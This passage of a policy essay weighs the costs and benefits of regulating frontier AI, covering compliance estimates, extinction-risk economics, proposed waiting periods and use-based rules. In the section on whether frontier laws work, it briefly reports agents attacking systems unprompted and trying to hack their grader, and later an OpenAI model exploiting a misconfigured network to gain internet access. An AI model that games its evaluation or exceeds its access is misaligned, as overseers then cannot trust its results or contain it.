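| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The percentages depend heavily on how one measures the investment. The Future Society counted the full price of the chips because a developer has to secure them before it can start, even though it can reuse them for later models. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that training a model with 10^26 FLOP cost roughly $100 million in 2023. The same €1.4 million is about 1.5% of that sum, which is some twenty times the published share but still small.

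The estimate of the extra cost may be too low. The Future Society wanted strict rules and used its result to recommend tougher duties than the negotiators were considering. Some of its assumptions weaken its case by raising the estimate, such as Californian salaries and a second outside evaluation after a failed first one. But it also assumed that developers already have teams that look for dangerous behaviour, and counted only five additional people. A developer that takes safety seriously may need many more. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards work. At the €425,000 a year that The Future Society allowed for its best-paid testers, 100 people would cost €42.5 million a year. A law that required this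 much of developers who do not already do it would be far more expensive than the table suggests.

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required developers of the largest models to report to it every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total, for at most 15 companies. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) divided the total by 15 and got 333 hours per company. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, suspected this was too low and asked three language models to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours needed in the first year. The estimates were 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude.

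Rinehart concludes from this and similar exercises that official estimates are probably too optimistic. But for this rule, two of the three answers were close to the official figure, and a language model's guess about office work is weak evidence either way. Industry groups also told the department that 5,000 hours was too few, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company thought each firm could spend between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Official estimates of paperwork can be too low or too high. A 2018 government audit cited by Rinehart found one estimate up to $270 million too low and another more than 12 million hours too high.

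Even if all 15 companies spent $815,500 a year, the total would be only about $12 million. The number of companies covered affects this total more than the hours each one spends. California officially estimates that a risk assessment under its privacy law takes only 120 hours per firm, but the state expects a first-year cost of about $207 million because the requirement could apply to tens of thousands of businesses.

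### Could AI do the compliance work?

These costs may fall as AI improves. In a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI agents to take over much of the work of complying with AI rules. Agents could test other models for dangerous abilities, watch for security incidents, draft legally required reports and track changes in the law. A few developers already use models to search for faults in other models. O'Keefe and Frazier generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but they agree that cheaper compliance would ease that disagreement.

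They propose "automatability triggers", under which legislatures pass some rules now but the rules take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. Their example is a law that fines anyone who exports certain models without permission. It covers models that cost more than $10 million to train and that raise an untrained person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50%. At present, testing a model for this effect takes human experts, whom a small developer may not be able to afford. Under the sample clause, the law would therefore start one month after the Secretary of Commerce finds that a suitable automated test exists. The test could wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones. It would also have to cost no more than $10,000 per model and be available to every firm on fair terms.

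O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge the danger that models able to help with a pathogen could arrive before the cheap test does. They also point out that someone could misuse the test by training a model to score as highly as possible on it. A trigger seems poorly suited to rules for frontier developers, because it might save them about a million dollars per model while leaving the largest risks unregulated. It makes more sense for duties that also fall on small firms, where the expense is a bigger part of the objection.

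Automation also cannot shorten a wait that the law prescribes, such as a requirement that a developer keep the weights of its best model to itself for six months. Experience outside AI suggests that delay can easily be a bigger burden than the paperwork. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2014 report on the environmental impact statements that US agencies must prepare before major projects. A statement cost between $250,000 and $2 million, but the average one took 1,675 days to complete. Most companies planning a power line would mind a delay of four and a half years much more than the bill.

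### How much danger is faster growth worth?

The cost of delaying AI depends on how much good it would have done. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the working-paper version of his 2024 article, asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises growth from about 2% a year to 10%, but each year of using it carries some chance of killing everyone. People can stop whenever they like and keep the income they have reached. Another year of AI is worth the danger as long as

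growth rate > yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life

with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. For an average American it is about 6, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000. If the risk is 1% a year, the right-hand side is 6%, which is less than 10%, so people should use AI. If the risk is 2%, the right-hand side is 12% and they should not use it for even one year.

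As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. If AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, they should stop using it when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves a person's life by the same amount. People then keep using AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before. They then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

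Jones's second model treats AI as a single gamble in which either everyone dies at once or growth is faster forever. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth taking. Jones also considers an AI that immediately makes consumption unlimited, and one that halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
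|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, unlimited wealth is worth only a 7.1% risk. An average American's well-being is then 6 on a scale that cannot go above 7, however rich she becomes, so she would accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death, about 14%, to reach 7. But ordinary growth would eventually give her some of that improvement anyway. In Jones's model, that growth is worth about half as much as unlimited wealth now, so she should accept only half the risk.

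Longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction much more than greater wealth does. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do, and they offset extinction risk directly because both affect how long people live. When γ is 2, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. Giving more weight to future people can lower or raise the acceptable risk. If they count almost as much as people today, the acceptable risk for unlimited wealth falls to 3.1%, but with longer lives it rises to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

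The value of γ is uncertain, but few people would accept what a γ of 1 implies, which is that unlimited consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones calls this "unappealing" and notes that a large literature in economics uses higher values. The assumption about lifespan is harder to judge, because nobody knows whether AI will halve the death rate. Most of the case for taking large risks depends on that assumption.

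Jones compares using AI with never using it, whereas most frontier rules would only postpone it. He mentions that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower, but does not model waiting. His second model can be used to estimate roughly how much risk a delay must remove to be worthwhile. With a γ of 2 and an initial risk of 1%, delaying AI for a year breaks even if it removes about 0.2 percentage points of the risk. If AI would also halve the death rate as soon as it arrived, the delay would have to remove about 0.6 points. So a long delay must reduce the risk considerably to be worthwhile for someone who expects AI to save many lives.

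### A waiting period for new models

In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he argued for slower progress. In 2023 he had seen little point in slowing down, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

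*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five elements. The law would require developers to assess risks, undergo testing and audits, and let outside evaluators work alongside their staff. It would also set a speed limit on AI that improves AI and pace frontier development more broadly. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for its own AI research. The worry is that each model could help build a better one, faster than anyone could check them. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Separately, it has postponed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January.

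A waiting period of this kind should cost the public less than an equally long delay in releasing a model. It restricts what the developer does with the model in its own laboratory, so customers can in principle use the model in the meantime. They do have to wait somewhat longer for later models.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that loss with a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both delays are much shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes for. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate,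 as he had wanted companies to stop.

But a shorter delay also has to remove less risk to be worthwhile. If a year's delay has to remove 0.6 percentage points of risk, a 126-day delay has to remove about 0.2 points and a 37-day delay about 0.06. Whether two weeks of study per model could remove even that much depends on what the researchers do with the time.

### What slower progress costs customers

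A developer can also make AI safer by moving computing power to safety research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) modelled where that computing power should come from. The developer in Gan's model initially uses 50% of its computing power for research on better AI models, 45% for serving customers and 5% for safety research. Over 18 months, its AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. If nothing changes, the chance that people lose control of AI during this period is 75% in the model.

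Suppose a regulator lets customers lose up to 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received, which is about two months' worth. The developer can then raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety research from 5% to almost 15%, while the customers' share falls from 45% to about 35%. Customers lose more than a fifth of their computing power but a smaller part of its value, because Gan assumes that their last requests are worth less to them than their first. If the developer does more of the extra safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, without any delay to new models.

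The developer could instead take the computing power from research on better models. Halving that research would delay the end of the period by only about four months, because the supply of chips keeps growing and progress does not depend on chips alone. The slowdown would give safety researchers more time before each new model, but it would also expose people to the dangers of existing models for longer and make customers wait for better ones.

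Gan finds that customers should give up computing power if they could use most of what the developer frees when its research is finished, because they would lose a lot if research finished late. If they would end up with less than about 64% of the total, research should give up some computing power as well. The answer also depends on how the developer initially divides its computing power. Based on accounts from one developer, at least 73% of its spending on compute appears to go to things other than serving paying customers, and on those figures slowing research does less harm than reducing service to customers.

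The fall from 75% to 51% depends on Gan's assumptions, so it isn't evidence that safety research works that well. He took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%. If he starts from a 25% risk instead, the same policy lowers it to 14%. The model is more useful for comparing ways to fund safety than for deciding how much to fund, especially because it measures the cost in lost services rather than dollars.

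### Losing ground to rivals

Delay can also increase the danger if a less careful developer uses the time to catch up. Amodei wrote in November that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even a six-week delay is a large sacrifice for a company that waits alone. A law would make them all wait together. Amodei also has a commercial interest in such a law, because his company has already slowed down and its American rivals may not have.

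A US law would not bind Chinese developers. O'Keefe and Frazier note that some commentators fear too much regulation would make the United States lose its lead, although China has also intervened in its own AI companies. To see when this fear is justified, suppose that without a rule, a US developer is sure to build a dangerous system first, with a 1% chance of disaster. The rule would halve that chance, but a less careful rival would run a 2% risk. If the rule gives the rival a one-in-three chance of getting there first, the overall risk is two thirds of 0.5% plus one third of 2%, which is still 1%, so the rule would not reduce the risk. If the rival's chance is only one in ten, the overall risk falls to 0.65%.

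So the length of the delay relative to the lead matters. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that a rival would need about a year to catch up. A delay of 126 days would use up about a third of that lead, and a delay of 37 days about a tenth. Testing and reporting duties that cost a million dollars per model would hardly affect the lead.

The problem is bigger for someone who thinks safety will take much longer. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slower progress, far more than the US lead allows. He proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei also hopes for cooperation with China, but thinks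 democracies must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. An authoritarian victory would also do harm that a count of expected deaths leaves out.

### How much risk must a rule remove?

These figures are only illustrative and again value a life at $10 million. A disaster that killed all 340 million people in the United States would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. A rule that cost $1 billion a year would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of that disaster by about 3 in 10 million. A six-week delay to models that would add $260 billion a year to U.S. output would cost $30 billion, so it would have to lower that yearly chance by about 9 in a million to break even.

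Testing alone would cost much less. If 15 developers each released four models a year and spent $1.5 million testing each one, the total would be $90 million a year. The next table shows how much regulation would have to reduce the yearly probability of a disaster to justify each of these costs.

| Disaster | Loss | Testing, $90 million | Rule, $1 billion | Delay, $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
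| Everyone in the US dies | $3.4 quadrillion | 1 in 38 million | 1 in 3.4 million | 1 in 113,000 |
| 1 million deaths | $10 trillion | 1 in 111,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 333 |
| Huge cyberattack, no deaths | $300 billion | 1 in 3,333 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 10 |
| 10,000 deaths | $100 billion | 1 in 1,111 | 1 in 100 | 3 in 10 |
| 1,000 deaths | $10 billion | 1 in 111 | 1 in 10 | Impossible |

The required reductions in the first row should be judged as shares of the risk itself. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI comes to about 5 in 100,000 a year. The $1 billion rule would have to remove about 0.6% of that risk, which seems modest. The $30 billion delay would have to remove about 18% of it, every year if the delay recurs, and a sceptic could reasonably doubt that it would.

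A costly delay is justified only if it could prevent very large losses. Preventing a disaster that would kill 1,000 people would not justify a delay costing $30 billion, even if the disaster were otherwise certain. Testing could still be worthwhile for disasters of that size, because it would only have to prevent one every 111 years to cover its cost.

The cyberattack in the table resembles one that Amodei described in September. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, and he put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. If he is right that this could happen so soon, a $1 billion rule that lowered the yearly chance of such an attack by a third of a percentage point would be worth its cost even without counting the risk of extinction.

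The benefits of AI could raise the required risk reductions again. If a delay postponed an AI that would halve a death rate of 1% a year, each year of waiting would result in 1.7 million more American deaths, a loss valued at $17 trillion. To be worthwhile, the delay would then have to lower the chance of everyone dying by half a percentage point, more than 500 times the reduction required for the $30 billion delay in the table. Much of the disagreement about slowing AI down comes from different expectations of how much would be lost by waiting.

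### Do frontier laws reduce the risk?

A rule may need to remove only a tiny amount of risk to justify its cost, and still remove none. Waiting for disasters makes it difficult to tell whether the rule works. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year, there is a 99% chance that none will happen in ten years even if the rule does nothing. The best available evidence covers smaller things, such as what companies disclose and how often their models misbehave.

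California's law on frontier models, SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, is one of the first chances to collect this evidence. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose what they do and gives public bodies a way to check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this as a way out of a dilemma in which governments may choose bad rules if they act early and may be too late if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence that helps them choose better rules later. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

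That is a more modest aim than preventing a catastrophe. Ziosi calls the law a critical first step, but argues that California still needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents. The state also has to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. In the year after the law passed, models exploited previously unknown software flaws that they had found themselves, and got into outside databases without permission. Amodei describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading them.

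These incidents show that disclosure does not always prevent dangerous behaviour, though SB 53 may have prevented others. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that the existing transparency laws are insufficient, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. He wants mandatory tests and audits for frontier models, and wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of any model that fails them.

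Disclosure rules add little where companies already publish their safety plans. A company that finds and reports a serious fault may still release the model unless the law or its customers give it a reason not to. Stricter rules could prevent more harm, but they would bring back the cost of delay, because a government that can block models can also delay safe ones by mistake.

A disclosure law can still be worth its cost if it helps a government decide whether to adopt a stricter one. Suppose a strict rule would cost $10 billion and would prevent $50 billion of harm if frontier models are very dangerous, but none if they are not. If there is a 10% chance that they are, the rule's expected benefit is only $5 billion, so the government should not adopt it. Now suppose the government could learn from company reports whether the models are very dangerous before it decides. It would adopt the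 rule only if they were, which gives it a 10% chance of a net benefit of $40 billion, so the reports are worth $4 billion. Even if the reports had only a 10% chance of providing the answer, they would be worth $400 million, far more than the $12 million that reporting might cost.

This works only if the government can act quickly on what it learns. Amodei complained in June that legislation moves very slowly while AI advances "at a lightning pace". If a strict rule took three years to pass and the danger arrived after one, accurate reports would not help much.

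## Why might the same rules fail the test for smaller models?

A testing duty that a frontier developer would hardly notice can cost more than it is worth when it also applies to thousands of small firms. The argument for targeting the frontier runs as follows:

1. The worst harms require the most capable models.
2. Only a few firms build those models.
3. Those firms can afford the fixed costs of safety rules.
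4. Other AI mostly causes ordinary harms, which are already unlawful or which people can correct after they appear.
5. Therefore a dollar of regulatory cost buys more safety at the frontier than elsewhere.

The first three premises support rules for frontier developers. Only the fourth gives a reason to spare everyone else.

### The evidence behind the premises

To show that the worst harms require frontier models, researchers have to compare what people can do with and without such a model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the white paper from which much of the argument comes, counts a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk. A model that repeats weapon instructions that are already easy to find adds little risk. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) cites studies suggesting that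 models at the level of GPT-4, released in 2023, could slightly improve a layperson's ability to carry out a biological attack, but not an expert's. Ritchie and colleagues considered later models more worrying.

The premise also holds only if smaller models are much less dangerous and remain so as capabilities spread. Some specialised models are already exceptions. When researchers had a drug-discovery system look for toxic molecules, it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues exclude such systems from their definition of frontier AI and suggest targeted rules for them.

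Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of frontier firms in the United States at five to ten, with systems that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The case for targeting frontier models depends on that number staying small. Anderljung and colleagues concede that if millions of people could build such models, governments might do better to regulate how people use them. The case also depends on the firms keeping control of their models, because a company's safeguards do little once someone steals the model or the company publishes it.

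On cost, Anderljung and colleagues suggested exempting models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A firm that can buy more computing than that can probably pay for safety tests too. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a rule for the most compute-intensive models automatically exempts smaller developers.

A million dollars of paperwork uses up a million dollars' worth of work whether a large company or a start-up pays for it, so a firm's ability to pay doesn't make a rule more efficient. Fixed costs do more damage among small firms because some of them will give up, and their customers will then lose the product as well. An analyst therefore needs to know how many firms would close or never start, as well as how much the others would spend.

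The case against broad rules depends most on the claim that existing law already deals with ordinary harms, because a new rule adds only the protection that existing law lacks. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material are already illegal, whatever tools the offender uses. But for the claim to hold, victims must also notice the harm, prove who caused it and recover their losses. Ritchie and colleagues doubt that this always works for discrimination in Britain, where the Equality Act was largely designed with human decisions in mind. A mortgage program may reject people because of a complicated stand-in for ethnicity, and intent is harder to prove when a program makes the decision than when a bank manager does. Small losses may also go uncompensated, since hardly anyone will sue over $100, even if a faulty product costs a million people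 that much, or $100 million in total.

Some people would rely on lawsuits even at the frontier. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, wants product liability rather than government approval to discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Under the EU's new strict liability rules, which start on 9 December 2026, the maker of a defective product pays for the damage even if it was not careless. Liability works less well for catastrophes. A firm worth $1 billion cannot pay for $100 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to worry about the other $99 billion. This is why Anderljung and colleagues want to regulate development only for models that could do harm too serious to remedy afterwards.

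### A worked comparison

The figures below are invented, except for the $10 million value of a statistical life. They show how many deaths a rule would have to prevent each year to repay its compliance cost.

| Who complies | Yearly cost per developer | Total yearly cost | Deaths to prevent each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 frontier developers | $10 million | $100 million | 10 |
| 10,000 small developers | $200,000 | $2 billion | 200 |
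| 10,000 small developers | $2,000 | $20 million | 2 |

The $200,000 duty might consist of detailed documentation and an outside audit, while the $2,000 duty might be a short form and a promise to report serious accidents. The $200,000 duty costs each small firm a fiftieth of what a frontier developer pays, but there are a thousand times as many small firms, so their total cost is 20 times as high.

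To pass the test, the frontier rule must prevent one death a year for each frontier developer, while the $200,000 duty must prevent one a year for every 50 small developers. The frontier rule therefore gives better value only if it prevents more than 50 times as much harm per developer. That seems likely if frontier models could cause mass deaths and most small developers make scheduling software. To give better value than the $2,000 duty, the frontier rule would have to prevent more than 5,000 times as much, which is much less certain.

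Whether a rule for small developers passes depends on how heavy the duty is as well as on how capable their models are. Suppose the heavy duty on small firms would prevent 50 deaths a year. It would cost $40 million per death prevented and fail the test. The light duty would cost 1% as much, so it would pass if it prevented just two of those deaths, or 4% of the total. The first precautions a firm takes often achieve the most, so the light duty could well prevent that many.

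The table also leaves out firms that close. If the heavy duty drove 1,000 of the 10,000 small developers out of business, the remaining 9,000 would spend $1.8 billion on compliance. If each lost product had been worth $500,000 a year to its owners and customers together, the loss would add $500 million. The rule would then have to prevent 230 deaths a year instead of 200.

Even if rules for frontier models buy more safety per dollar, rules for smaller models could still pass a cost-benefit test. A government can adopt both kinds of rule if each is worth its cost. It has to choose only if something is scarce, such as regulators' attention. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a very broad law could divert officials from the most serious risks, especially as the government has few technical experts. A cap on total regulatory costs, like the one US agencies now face, would also force a choice.

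### How a case for frontier rules became a case against broad ones

*Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued for treating frontier models differently from other software because dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a released model, and copies can spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, reports to regulators and enforcement, which might eventually include licences.

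Anderljung and colleagues considered who would bear the costs of regulation, though they did not carry out a cost-benefit analysis. They wanted clear exemptions to avoid overburdening small and academic developers, whose models would probably add very little to the overall risk. But they described frontier rules as one part of a larger set of policies and called for urgent action on the risks of existing systems.

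After the European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024, City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, criticized most of the law for ignoring scale, which it said was what made recent AI different. The Act put software for screening job applications in the same high-risk category as medical devices and critical infrastructure. City Journal argued that existing discrimination law should be enough for hiring, since it makes no difference whether an employer uses software to discriminate. It called the special duties for the largest general-purpose models the most reasonable part of the Act, and recommended overseeing the leading laboratories and postponing more comprehensive rules.

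That advice favors frontier rules instead of broad ones, whereas the 2023 paper treated them as an addition to broad rules. City Journal did not estimate what the high-risk rules would cost or how much discrimination they might prevent, so its argument depends largely on the fourth premise.

Ritchie and colleagues, one of whom co-led the 2023 paper, take a position between the two. They support the Labour Party's 2024 promise of binding rules for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models in Britain. Developers know more about their models than customers do and can change the training data or teach a model to refuse harmful requests. If thousands of products come to depend on a few models, one fault could also affect them all, which is similar to the reason for supervising the largest banks.

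They also argue that obstacles to using AI may do more economic harm than obstacles to developing it, because competition will probably pass most of AI's economic value on to the people who use it. To deal with ordinary harms, they still want Parliament to update existing discrimination law and clarify who is liable. They also favour risk assessments and voluntary guidelines for biological design tools, which can help scientists make vaccines but might also help someone find a dangerous virus.

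By late 2026, people on both sides of the American debate supported limiting strict rules to frontier models. Three states had passed frontier laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them. Anthropic had also drafted a federal bill. It would allow a model to be blocked only if the threatened harm exceeded $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Fifty deaths at $10 million each come to $500 million, so both limits are far above the harm that most software could do.

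Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He objected to its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is about a hundredth of the compute associated with leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026), and he expected the bill to reach many start-ups. With a threshold that low, a growing share of the firms covered would resemble the small developers in the table.

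### Should governments regulate uses and leave models alone?

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) is an early reply to the 2023 paper, written by Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai. Howard argues that a model only calculates, so it cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses it. He compares models to computers and pens, whose makers are not responsible for what other people do with them. He would regulate risky applications and require anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it, with safety checks in some cases. He therefore praised the EU's planned rules for high-risk uses and opposed rules for large models. City Journal later took the opposite position on both.

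In a milder version of this view, frontier developers do need some oversight. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in every industry that uses AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers cannot do it alone.

Rules on how models are used work best when regulators can find the users. A health inspector can check how a hospital uses a model, but a terrorist will not register his use. Anderljung and colleagues argue that rules for particular industries would therefore miss some of the most serious risks. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of AI agents that commit 10,000 frauds in a day. The police would have to deal with each one, and the model's developer might face no consequences. If the developer could stop half of those frauds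 with one safeguard, the safeguard would almost certainly cost less than 5,000 investigations.

Many industries also have rules at several stages. Ritchie and colleagues point out that a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, and a doctor still has to prescribe it properly. Aircraft makers, airlines and pilots each have their own duties.

Rules on how AI is used can also be expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that they are often more onerous than rules on models, because every customer has to comply and some will decide not to use AI at all. This is the same problem as in the table, but with even more firms. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) notes that such rules may also fail to reach the largest developers, who have the most influence over the technology's direction.

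Howard's claim that developing a model cannot be harmful looks weaker now that developers run capable agents during training. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that exploited a badly configured network in September and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused some training while it improved security. Howard could reply that running a model inside a laboratory is already a use, but then a rule on uses would have to cover the laboratory. Lorica thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and usually prefers to rely on each industry's existing laws, but supports security requirements, incident reports and independent testing for frontier developers.

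### Would frontier rules concentrate power?

Howard also fears that frontier rules would give a few companies too much power. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never help a criminal, so a regulator who insists on safety will keep the full model from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. People inside the company can still study the model, modify it and use it to build better ones, which increases their lead. Outsiders who want the same power will try to steal the model or take control of the company. A licensing board would decide who may compete, and existing companies would have a strong incentive to influence it.

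He thinks governments should not adopt frontier rules, however capable AI becomes. If its abilities turn out to be modest, he argues, the rules are unnecessary. If it becomes the most powerful technology in history, restricting it to a few companies could be more dangerous than sharing it.

The dilemma leaves out models of intermediate power. A model might help someone make a weapon that kills thousands without making its owner stronger than a state. Rules for such a model could be useful without creating the imbalance that Howard fears. The high cost of training also concentrates the industry even without rules, so only the concentration that rules add is an argument against them.

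Some rules limit competition more than others. A licensing requirement can keep a new competitor out of the market, while a duty to report accidents leaves it free to enter. Howard himself favours some disclosure. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged the danger of market concentration and of regulators who serve the industry. They suggested that governments should be able to act against abuses of market power and should help people get access to low-risk models.

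Cost-benefit analysis handles this objection poorly. Suppose a licence kept out a rival, and customers who spend $100 billion a year on AI services had to pay 1% more. They would lose about $1 billion a year, ten times the compliance cost of the frontier rule in the table. A standard analysis would count most of that as a transfer to the companies' shareholders, which leaves total wealth unchanged. It also has no accepted way to value political power in dollars, so someone who shares Howard's fear could accept every number in the table and still reject licences.

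Howard also advised waiting, because society would learn more about AI over time. This argument was more persuasive in 2023, before models could find and exploit unknown software flaws on their own.

### Should resilience and institutional reform come first?

Other critics take frontier AI seriously but doubt that controlling a few developers will be enough. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, rules that try to limit dangerous abilities to a few developers would eventually fail. Kapoor and his co-authors call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks.

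Kapoor and colleagues also think that people and organisations change more slowly than AI does, and that this will limit how quickly AI has effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They would ask how regulators could make testing faster, whereas the usual responses are to ignore the trials or treat them as a fixed limit. They also criticise people who defend existing arrangements for their own sake, such as opponents of self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. In a cost-benefit analysis, a reform that lets people use a safer product sooner reduces the forgone benefit.

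In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that the US government has taken shortcuts by applying old laws to new technologies, and that these make later changes harder, as shortcuts in programming do. They see the current rush to regulate frontier AI as adding more quick fixes. They want Congress to rebuild the regulatory system and create an expert agency.

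Resilience protects against many sources of danger. A power company that can recover from a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker used a frontier model, an old one or no AI at all. The need may be urgent, since *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

But better institutions take time to build, and a serious danger could arrive first. A frontier reporting rule that costs perhaps $12 million a year would take little money away from building them. The proposals are compatible in principle, because Kapoor and colleagues favour a broad range of defences, and the 2023 paper recommended that companies that make DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences.

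However, adopting both a frontier rule and DNA screening is not always worth the cost. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a biological attack that would cause $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $200 million a year. Suppose also that each measure would halve the remaining risk and cost $60 million a year. Either measure alone would pass the test because it would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year. Adding the second would prevent only another $50 million, which is less than it would cost.

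In that example the government could start with either measure. But if people could soon download models with the same dangerous abilities, screening would be the better choice, because it would keep working while the frontier rule lost much of its effect.

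## What harm does AI outside the frontier do?

Fairly simple software has generated false debt claims against hundreds of thousands of people. Image models that run on a home computer have produced sexual pictures of real people without their consent. Such cases are the main evidence against regulating only the frontier, because the argument for exempting everyone else depends on existing law being able to deal with the harm other AI does.

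Some harms require a model with a particular ability, such as making realistic images. Others depend on what an organisation uses a system for, even if the system only does arithmetic. A small error also does a lot of damage when one program assesses millions of people. A rule for the most capable models can help only with harms that require those models.

### False debts in Australia and the Netherlands

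From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme called Robodebt to recover welfare payments it thought people had received by mistake. The government claimed A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, according to The Adviser's *47540 robodebt victims set to share in record 475m settlement*.

The scheme took each person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the income they had reported for each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months while earning nothing. Averaging spreads her income to A$500 a fortnight across the whole year, so she appears to have hidden A$6,500 while on benefits. To clear herself, she had to find payslips that could be several years old.

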